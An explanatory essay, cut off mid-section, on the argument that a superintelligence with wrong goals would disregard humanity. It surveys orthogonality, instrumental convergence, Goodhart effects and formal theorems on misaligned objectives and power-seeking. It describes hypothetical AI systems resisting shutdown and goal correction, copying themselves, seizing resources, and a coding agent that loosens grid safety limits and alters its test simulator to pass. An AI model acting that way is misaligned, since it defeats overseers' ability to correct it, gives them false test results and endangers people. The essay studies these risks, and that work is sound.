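# Would a superintelligence with the wrong goals disregard humanity? The argument from optimisation and indifference

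## What the argument says and where it came from

Since at least 1960, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have worried that a very capable machine could do people great harm without malice. The modern version concerns superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including scientific discovery, sound judgement and social skills. The definition excludes a chess computer, which is good at only one thing. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which are not integrated enough to count as one intellect and do many things worse than a single person can.

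According to the argument, the danger arises because the system pursues one thing while people value many, and the system is far better than people at achieving its goal. The system need not hate people, who matter to it only as quantities it can adjust, material it can use, or obstacles.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Writers divide the argument up in different ways, but most versions fit the following outline.

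1. A sufficiently capable system steers the world by an objective.
2. That objective leaves out some of what people value, or gives it too little weight.
3. Strong optimisation for the objective sacrifices what the objective leaves out.
4. Resources and control help with almost any objective, so the system has a reason to seek them.
5. A superintelligence that sought them would succeed.

Therefore people lose much of what they value, without any malice on the system's part.

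The best-known illustration comes from the same 2003 paper. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to alter that goal. A well-meaning team might create such a system by making a large mistake in designing its goals. The system then turns first the earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example is deliberately silly, and a goal of calculating digits of pi would illustrate the point equally well, because that goal doesn't include people either and more computers would always help with it.

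Premises 3 and 4 describe separate routes to harm, and the example contains both. Premise 3 explains why a factory would poison a river that its objective omits, and premise 4 explains why the system would not stay in its factory. The outline is also weaker than it first appears, because premise 2 refers only to "some" of what people value. If an objective omits something minor, the premises support only a minor loss. To argue that the result would be ruin, a defender has to show either that the omissions would be serious or that premises 4 and 5 make even small omissions serious.

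An *objective* is the quantity or ranking of outcomes that a system actually pursues, whatever its makers intended. If a company wants its chess program to play entertaining games but the program selects only for winning, its objective is winning. An *optimiser* is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some objective, as a route planner does when it compares roads by driving time. The objective is often a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in that only partly matches what people want. Exam results, for example, are a proxy for learning.

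An agent values a *final goal* for its own sake and pursues an *instrumental goal* because it helps with something else. For an agent that exists to calculate pi, calculating more digits is the final goal and acquiring more computers is an instrumental one. A system is *misaligned* when its objective conflicts with what people want. The conflict can be slight, as with a navigation program that saves its user two minutes by sending traffic past a school, or grave, as with the paperclip maker. *Indifference* means giving human welfare no weight of its own, which is different from wishing people harm. For example, a contractor who drains a pond to lay a road is indifferent to the frogs.

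### The orthogonality thesis

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so a machine clever enough to rebuild the planet might still not see that paperclips aren't worth it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a planner of superhuman skill could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

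Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and left open whether a fully rational agent would need something more. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He will always choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what makes an agent dangerous. For the same reason, the thesis can still hold if we discover objective moral truths, even ones that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, provided that an agent can plan superbly without understanding them.

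Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely, so it removes one reason for rejecting premise 2 but doesn't establish it. To establish the premise, a defender also needs a claim about how systems acquire their objectives. Bostrom offered a tentative one, that a machine that values nothing but the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. He made that judgement before systems were trained on vast amounts of human writing, and it is now contested.

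### A short history

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), put forward the core of premises 2 and 3 in a lecture at the end of 1959. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy by studying past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener argued that this kind of learning hides from the designer many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. The machine's speed adds to the problem, because people may not find out that it needs to be stopped until it is too late.

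In one of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. In another, a machine that has learned warfare from war games wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt, they need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In both examples, a wrong purpose is enough to cause harm if the machine acts quickly and nobody can intervene in time, even if the machine is no more intelligent than its owner and has no goals beyond its task.

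The statistician I. J. Good added the extreme level of ability to the argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) was hardly a warning against building such a machine, since it opened with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an early ground for premise 5, though Good does not explain in this passage why a machine might fail to be docile.

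The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an answer in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He opened the paper by arguing that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself into other machines and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. This is premise 4. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so his claim was about the default and left open the possibility that careful design could prevent such behaviour.

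The same work offered a reason for premise 1. Economists describe an agent's preferences by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. In the talk that accompanied the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that an agent whose choices fit no such function will waste its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such faults, and would come closer to being an agent that maximises a single utility function. Bostrom was more cautious about this step four years later, because an agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and may save some effort.

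Also in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been writing about the problem for some years, gave the idea of indifference the wording that people still use. The machine neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In 2012 Bostrom combined the orthogonality thesis with *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental ones, such as survival and acquiring resources. In a footnote he made the same point as Yudkowsky, writing that human beings might constitute threats to such an agent and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

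Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public in 2014. That year the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, restated premise 3 in terms of the variables that an objective leaves unconstrained. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, instead of giving them a fixed objective to maximise. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the starkest version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025.

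The conclusion grew stronger over these decades. Wiener advised people to be sure of their purposes. In 2012 Bostrom held that one "cannot blithely assume" that a machine calculating pi would leave human interests alone, which is a claim about where the burden of proof lies. *The Problem* (2024), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research organisation with which Yudkowsky and Soares are associated, goes much further. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Such a forecast needs much more support than a warning, so the institute argues that the system is "very likely" to be goal-directed and "very likely" to have the wrong goals, where the orthogonality thesis would show only that both are possible. The statement also cites two estimates by the AI pioneer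 Geoffrey Hinton, a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years and a later figure above 50%, so even people who take the danger very seriously have not settled on how probable it is.

### Death, loss of control and loss of value

Discussions of the argument often conflate three claims: that a superintelligence would kill people, that people would lose control, and that the future would contain little of what people value. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines the field of AI existential safety as the prevention of risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. That definition is sensible for a research field, but it can cover quite different events, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another.

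Extinction is the most specific claim. It requires that killing people serves the system's objective, or that people die as a side effect and the system has no sufficient reason to spare them. *Disempowerment*, humanity's loss of the ability to steer its own future, can happen without anyone dying. A superintelligence that kept people safe and comfortable but ignored their votes and laws would have disempowered them. Premises 4 and 5 bear most directly on disempowerment, because control is useful to the system whether or not human bodies are.

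A future could also be poor in value even if nobody died or objected to it. Besides the paperclip catastrophe, Bostrom's 2003 paper mentioned a "false utopia", which people might now judge desirable, and might ask for, but in which things essential to human flourishing have been lost for good. Conversely, someone who thinks that machines could lead worthwhile lives may believe that humanity could die out and leave a valuable future behind, while still regarding the extinction as a terrible loss. The conclusion of the five premises, that people lose much of what they value, covers all of these outcomes, so a defender of the argument who means extinction in particular has more to prove.

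### Which premise each side disputes

In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky gave him a numbered list of statements and asked which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the opening statement too full of jargon to judge. The request was still fair, because people who reject the argument disagree with very different parts of it.

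- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others who defend the argument in full accept all five premises.
- Writers who fear a gradual loss of control through markets and governments keep the conclusion but deny that it needs premise 5, since institutions could stop serving people without any machine seizing power.
- Critics who think the argument stops short of catastrophe dispute what follows from premise 4: that resources are useful, they reply, does not show that a system would pursue them on a ruinous scale.
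- Those who expect greater intelligence to bring better values reject the orthogonality thesis, and with it the main support for premise 2.
- Sceptics about optimisers dispute premise 1, on the ground that training may produce a bundle of habits and dispositions with no single objective behind them.
- Others doubt premise 3 in its strong form, because a system with even a slight regard for people might leave them enough to live well if doing so cost it very little.

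Bostrom listed fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. A system with that ability could change what people value until they were content with whatever it gave them. This possibility also complicates the argument's conclusion, because it would then be unclear whether to measure people's losses by their original values or their new ones.

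## The case that an optimiser sacrifices what its objective leaves out

Russell's 2014 remark stated premise 3 more exactly. He made it on Edge.org, in reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) had argued in *The Myth Of AI* that stories about machines taking over distract people from the practical problem of how to stop anyone from doing harm with devices such as small armed drones. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, saw the danger in "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017). A decision is high-quality in this sense if it scores well on the machine's own objective, which may not match what people value.

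Suppose a system's objective depends on only k of the n variables that describe the world. Russell wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If one of those variables matters to people, the result may be very bad for them. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food did too.

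Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports another of Russell's examples, in which someone asks a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The machine might give tumours to the entire population so that it could run its trials in parallel. Its objective includes the time until there is a cure but omits the number of people who are ill. Each additional patient speeds up the research a little, so the fastest plan uses everybody. Language models already understand that people who ask for a cure don't want this, but a system can understand what people meant and still have an objective that ignores it.

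Russell was right to write "often". If the colour of the laboratory walls has no effect on how fast the research goes, the machine gains nothing by changing it. A system pushes an omitted variable to an extreme when it can improve its score by using that variable up or increasing it.

Adding a missing concern to the objective can still leave others out. Russell explained this difficulty to Pomeroy, in *The promises and perils of AI*, with the example of a machine told to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a catalytic reaction that works extremely well but consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. If its makers add oxygen to the objective, the next plan may poison the fish, and if they add the fish, the one after that may kill the seaweed. A human contractor would know that the client cares about things nobody has mentioned, and would come back to ask.

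### An example with three variables

Suppose that people value output x, clean air y and leisure z, that all three draw on the same 100 units of resources, and that the value of any division is √x + √y + √z. The square roots give each good diminishing returns, so going from 1 unit to 4 adds as much value as going from 4 to 9. An equal division is therefore best, with a total value of 17.3. Then a system whose objective is x alone takes control of the division. The table shows what happens if it can move only some of the resources to output, taking equal amounts from clean air and leisure. The last column uses natural logarithms instead of square roots.

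| Units moved to output | Output | Clean air and leisure, each | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 43.3 | 28.3 | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 53.3 | 23.3 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| 40 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| 60 | 93.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| 66.7 (all) | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | no lower limit |

When a system can move 10 units, people lose about half of one percent of the value they had, and would probably never notice. They lose 42% when a system with the same objective can move everything. The damage also speeds up. Moving the first 40 units reduces the value people have by less than 1.5, and moving the last 6.7 reduces it by 3.3, because people miss the last of their clean air far more than the first. Designers would therefore learn very little about the full-scale result from a small trial.

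It could even mislead them. Suppose the world starts with too little output, say 10 units, and 45 each of clean air and leisure, for a total value of 16.6. The system does good at first, raising value to 17.3 as output grows to 33 units, and people stay better off than at the start until output passes about 62. If the system carries on, value still falls to 10.0.

This rise and fall is a case of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. While output was scarce, more output was a good sign that people were better off. A system that selects for output alone pushes the world into a state where more output no longer indicates that.

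The result depends heavily on whether value is calculated with square roots or logarithms. With square roots, a world without clean air or leisure still scores 10, and 300 units of output and nothing else score 17.3, so a system that tripled the world's resources could take away all the clean air and leave people no worse off. That is absurd for air, though it may be about right for something inessential, such as wallpaper. Logarithms describe necessities better, because each halving of the clean air lowers value by the same amount, so value falls without limit as the air runs out. To conclude from Russell's remark that the outcome would be ruinous, a defender of the argument therefore has to show that the objective would omit, or nearly omit, a necessity.

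### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The human gives a robot, which stands for any AI system, an objective that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The robot's score rises whenever one of those J attributes increases. All L attributes compete for resources, so only some combinations are possible, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually gets arbitrarily close to the highest score available.

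Their first theorem is that if this process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute. That would raise its score, so the state would not be final. This result alone does not imply a disaster, because life at the floor might be tolerable.

The second theorem needs two conditions for the loss to be unlimited. The first is that, for every level of human utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. This excludes worlds in which some attribute can grow for ever and keep making up for losses elsewhere. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall so low that people are in a terrible position before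 it reaches its minimum. Under both conditions, human utility ends up below any given level, whichever J attributes the designers chose and however they combined them. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete objective that a robot could pursue to the end while human utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

The logarithmic version of the three-variable example meets both conditions if we measure each good by its logarithm. The square-root version does not, because its floor leaves people with 10.

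Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the model requires that the squares of the four attributes add up to no more than 100. The designers reward revenue and engagement because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard. As the system optimises for these, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes they reward.

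The loss in this example is fairly modest, though. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement reaches a total of about 14.1, with no diversity or well-being at all, so people lose about 30% of the possible total. The example therefore supports the claim that leaving attributes out of the objective is harmful much better than the claim that it is ruinous.

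### Stopping in time

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any rise in its score is then a real gain for people, since nothing else they care about has changed. But such a robot may be able to do very little. If all 100 units in the three-variable example are already in use and the objective is output alone, the robot cannot add output without taking from air or leisure. It also has to protect many things that nobody managed to write down. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

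Their other remedy lets the human replace the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of something unmentioned for a tiny gain in its score before the human checks. The only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from the omitted attributes only what it can use for the rewarded ones. The human then rewards the J attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they consume. For small enough changes, a higher score then means higher utility, and the human picks a new set of attributes before the changes become large. In the example that began with 10 units of output, the human would reward output and stop the robot when output was near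 33.

This works only if the human can see the state of every attribute, the robot changes the world slowly compared with human reactions, and the robot does not interfere with the human's ability to change its objective. Speed alone was enough to make Wiener's bottle factory fail. For a superintelligence, the last requirement is the most doubtful, because a system with a reason to seek control also has a reason to keep its objective from changing.

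Russell tries to remove that reason by proposing a machine that remains uncertain about what people want. He told Pomeroy that such a machine, whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, has an incentive to ask before it uses up the oxygen, because people might object. It also has an incentive to let them switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is doing something they dislike. He and his colleagues have worked out such solutions for formal problems they call assistance games. Someone would still have to build a machine that really has this objective and learns people's preferences without changing them to suit itself.

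### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

One possible response to the theorem above is to put every attribute into the objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy asked how much information a designer would have to supply for that to work. In their model, the objective can depend on every detail of the outcome, and it is a proxy only because it scores some outcomes wrongly.

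The argument concerns *consequentialist* objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the system produces them. An objective that rewards a system for imitating human actions is not consequentialist. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but this also means the system chooses the method.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any performance below a threshold that lies between two values. The *contemporary value* is the best result one can expect from behaviour that reflects no knowledge of the world or of human wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best result one can expect from a capable system whose objective is unrelated to human wishes. A superintelligent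 robot that skilfully maximises a random objective, for example, might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. They argue that the primordial value is usually much lower than the contemporary value. By this standard, random behaviour is safe and a catastrophe requires great competence.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the number of bits of information about people's true preferences that the proxy must contain if a fully capable system is to stay above the threshold:

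bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the one outcome it aims at, averaged over the environments it might face. It is calculated for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the primordial value. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses whose probabilities of heads are, respectively, the threshold and the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. In typical cases D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

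The formula rests on the idea that describing one safe outcome in full is not enough, because that outcome might turn out to be impossible. The system would need a second choice, a third and so on, about 1/p outcomes in all. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

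These figures are rough guesses, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them. Suppose that the threshold is 0.5, the primordial value plus half a standard deviation is 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. This is only a lower bound, so more may be needed, but half a gigabyte is not prohibitive. For D to reach even one terabyte, the 0.001 would have to be replaced by a number with trillions of zeros after the decimal point. Safe outcomes might be that rare among all conceivable sequences of observations, since nearly all of those are noise, but it is much less clear that they are that rare among the outcomes a system could bring about. The theorem does not address this question, because it assumes that what people want is independent of what is achievable.

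It also assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. The system could then learn that one blackout is terrible without learning anything about a blackout a minute longer. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes within a group have the same value. They argue that the list would often be just as long, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the new bound depends on the group that is easiest to reach. If one broad group, such as "the power grid goes on working roughly as it does now", were achievable in nearly every environment, 1/p would fall to about one and the bound would be much weaker. Real preferences also carry over between very different outcomes, since people object to being killed in all of them. Marklund and colleagues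 leave these richer kinds of generalisation to future work.

The paper adds a way for premise 3 to hold when the objective omits nothing in particular. In one example, a coding agent manages an energy grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designer could fix either fault after seeing it, but the theorem concerns the faults that remain.

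Marklund and colleagues also show that, under a mild condition, even very little information about human preferences can produce better results than the contemporary value if the designer limits the system's capabilities enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a system's behaviour close to that of an earlier version. The main theorem applies to an objective that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment, and the paper suggests continual learning of human preferences as a possible solution.

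### Is value fragile?

In 2009 Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that human values are *fragile*. He wrote that a future that does not inherit them in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". If designers left out only the dislike of boredom, a powerful system might replay a single excellent experience for ever. Leaving out the wish for contact with reality might lead to people spending their lives in simulations, and leaving out consciousness might produce a future that has every outward sign of flourishing but no one to experience it.

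In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that the nearest thing to a formal argument for this claim is a version of Goodhart's law called *extremal Goodhart*. Two measures of value may agree closely over the situations that people have met so far. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong measure is no better, judged by the right measure, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. Carlsmith does not regard this as a proof, because someone would still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

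He also passes on the researcher Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways of being slightly wrong, since each deletes one value entirely. In the three-variable example, a system that gives clean air no weight leaves people with 14.1 out of 17.3, while a system that gives it half its proper weight leaves them with 16.7. Giving a value too little weight can therefore do much less harm than leaving it out. But the example doesn't account for Yudkowsky's stronger claim that even small changes to an exact definition of happiness would quickly destroy most of its worth.

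Carlsmith observes that this reasoning counts against people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content to repeat a perfect experience for ever, or to live in a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, if they still held those views after careful reflection, giving them control of the future would be about as bad as giving it to the paperclip maker. The difficulty also arises for people with more ordinary opinions. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then part for opposite ends of the map. Under nearly all of them, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, but taken to their logical extremes they lead to entirely different worlds. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure might regard each other's ideal future as worthless. Taken to its conclusion,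 the argument implies that a person can trust only their present self, since even reading a book might change their values a little.

Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and neither does Yudkowsky. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better with the future than a paperclip maker would. If so, something must protect humans from the effects of differences in their values, and a defender of fragility has to say what it is and why an AI system would lack it. One candidate is that humans would converge on similar values after enough reflection, which Carlsmith calls a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that some human desires can be fully satisfied, in which case designers might be able to give a machine similar desires. A defender can reply that a machine's values may differ from ours far more than one person's differ from another's.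 That is reasonable, but it makes the size of the difference the central issue, and the original claim was that even a small difference would be enough.

### Trade-offs, obstacles and limits

All the formal results depend on trade-offs between what the objective rewards and what it omits, but some omitted things may help the system. If output depends on healthy workers, a system that maximises output will keep the air safe to breathe, even though its objective does not include air quality. Defenders reply that the system will protect workers' health only while it needs them, and only as much as the work requires. They add that at a large enough scale almost everything competes for the same land, energy and matter. That seems right for a system expanding without limit, but it means that premise 3 relies on premise 4 to produce a catastrophe. A system that stays in one factory may never come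 into conflict with most of what people value.

Another objection is that the mathematics treats the world as a set of variables that can be adjusted independently. Real variables depend on one another, other agents push back, and many states of the world can't be reached from the present one. A sensible agent might also avoid extreme states because they are often hard to reverse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model answers part of this, since its robot moves gradually and only through possible states. But they also assume that the robot eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible score, which is false for any existing system. This assumption matters a great deal, because in the table above a system that can move only 10 of the 100 units does almost no harm. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect little harm of this kind from weak systems, but it becomes less convincing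 as systems become able to reach more of the possible states. Caution about irreversible steps gives an agent reason to keep open the options that might improve its own score, but not those that matter only to people.

Designers could give the system an objective with diminishing returns, but this would affect its choices only when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. If it always knows, a system that maximises the square root of output makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises output, because whatever increases one increases the other. When the system has to take risks, diminishing returns give it less to gain from a gamble on enormous output.

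In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that even an AI with a fixed target, which seems to have no reason to do more than meet it, could be dangerous. He imagined an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods produce 10, efficient ones 15, and taking over the world to turn the universe into a widget factory produces 10⁶⁰. A system that maximises widgets prefers the takeover. Suppose instead that designers set a target of 15 and penalise the system by the square of the difference between its output and the target, and that accidents make production vary. The expected penalty is then the square of the average error plus the variance. Once the average is right, the system can still improve its score by reducing the variance, and Armstrong argued that it could do so by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers and removing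 people who might get in the way.

This shows that a modest target greatly weakens the incentive to take control but does not remove it. Suppose that ordinary production has a standard deviation of one widget, so that the expected penalty is 1, and that a successful takeover would reduce the penalty to zero, while a failed one would end production and incur a penalty of 15², or 225. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 225, which means a chance of success above about 99.6%. For the system that maximises widgets, with 10⁶⁰ of them to gain, a one in a billion billion chance of success would be enough. A limited objective could therefore restrain a system, but only for as long as taking control remained risky.

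## The case that almost any goal gives a reason to take resources and control

Premise 4, that resources and control help with almost any objective, is a case of instrumental convergence. Bostrom calls an instrumental goal *convergent* if achieving it would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals.

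Bostrom offered this argument as a way to predict what a superintelligence would do when nobody knows its final goal. If competent designers built it, we can expect it to pursue the goal they chose, and if it is a detailed copy of a human brain, it may share that person's motives. If neither is true, we can still ask what would help it achieve nearly any goal. The method should work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

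A machine doesn't need instincts for any of this, which is why Bostrom thought Omohundro's word "drive" unhelpful. People don't usually have a drive to file their tax returns, but most file them because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything they want.

### Five goals that help with most others

A chess-playing robot has a reason to survive because, as Omohundro explained, it can't play any more games once someone has switched it off. According to Bostrom, an agent can have this reason without valuing its own existence, as long as its goal extends into the future and it could help achieve that goal by still being there. But a program that only has to answer one question in the next second gains nothing by lasting until next week, and an agent that could hand its work to a better successor might have a reason to shut itself down.

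Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a system can protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing any one matters less. Each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

An agent also has a reason to keep its final goal, because it will continue working towards that goal only while it has it. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. Judged by the original goal, this change is worse than destroying the agent. Bostrom thought that keeping the goal is more basic than survival for software, which can move between machines and copy itself exactly. Little is lost when one copy ends if another with the same goal continues. This reason to keep the goal makes a faulty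 objective harder to correct later, because the system will count the correction as a loss.

In some cases, though, an agent may have reason to change its final goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would otherwise make deals with it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent makes itself value revenge, even when taking it leaves the agent worse off, to deter attackers. An agent might also delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never affect a decision, or it might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate.

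Some goals refer only to the machine's own records. If the chess robot's goal is to make the number in its register of wins as large as possible, it can stop playing and simply increase the number. Omohundro compared this to rats with wires in their pleasure centres, which pressed a button all day and refused food. Such a robot would no longer have a reason to play chess, but it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off if that might reset the register.

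A system benefits from improving its algorithms or its rate of learning because the improvement helps with every later decision. But if it slightly altered its own goals while rewriting its code, it might behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence, so Omohundro expected it to study itself and spell out its goals first. He doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement, because a system that was blocked from its own code, or given something like a revulsion to changing itself, could build another program to do the improved computation.

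Bostrom's list also includes better technology, which lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. A cheaper solar panel would help both a paperclip maker and a machine that calculates pi. But research takes time and materials, so an agent with a small or urgent task might do better with the tools it already has.

The resources Omohundro had in mind are space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Having more of them obviously helps a system whose goal has no upper limit, such as making paperclips. A system with a limited goal, like Armstrong's widget maker, would gain much less.

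Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that the usefulness of such goals is enough to predict a catastrophe.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) identifies a source of power-seeking in the structure of the environments in which agents act. This source does not depend on psychology, which matters because some researchers suspect that the idea of machines seeking power comes from projecting human ambition onto them.

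They used a standard model called a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the chosen action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects the reward of each state it visits. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest expected total of discounted rewards.

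Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each reward function R stands for a goal, and V(s, γ) is the total that an optimal policy for R collects from state s onwards. The power of the state is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer change. The fraction in front converts the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average per step.

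Their main example has eight states. An agent starts in a corridor, from which it can enter a left room, a right room, or a shutdown state. Once it enters any of these, it can't leave. Each room has an entrance that leads to an upper spot and a lower spot. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay only at the lower spot, and if it goes to the upper one it has to move down on the next step.

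Suppose that the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same reward forever, which is 0.5 on average, so the shutdown state has a power of 0.5. From the lower spot of the right room, the agent can choose the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average, so that spot has a power of 2/3. The lower spot of the left room has a power of (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is less than 2/3 because the agent can be in the upper spot only half the time, even when that spot is better.

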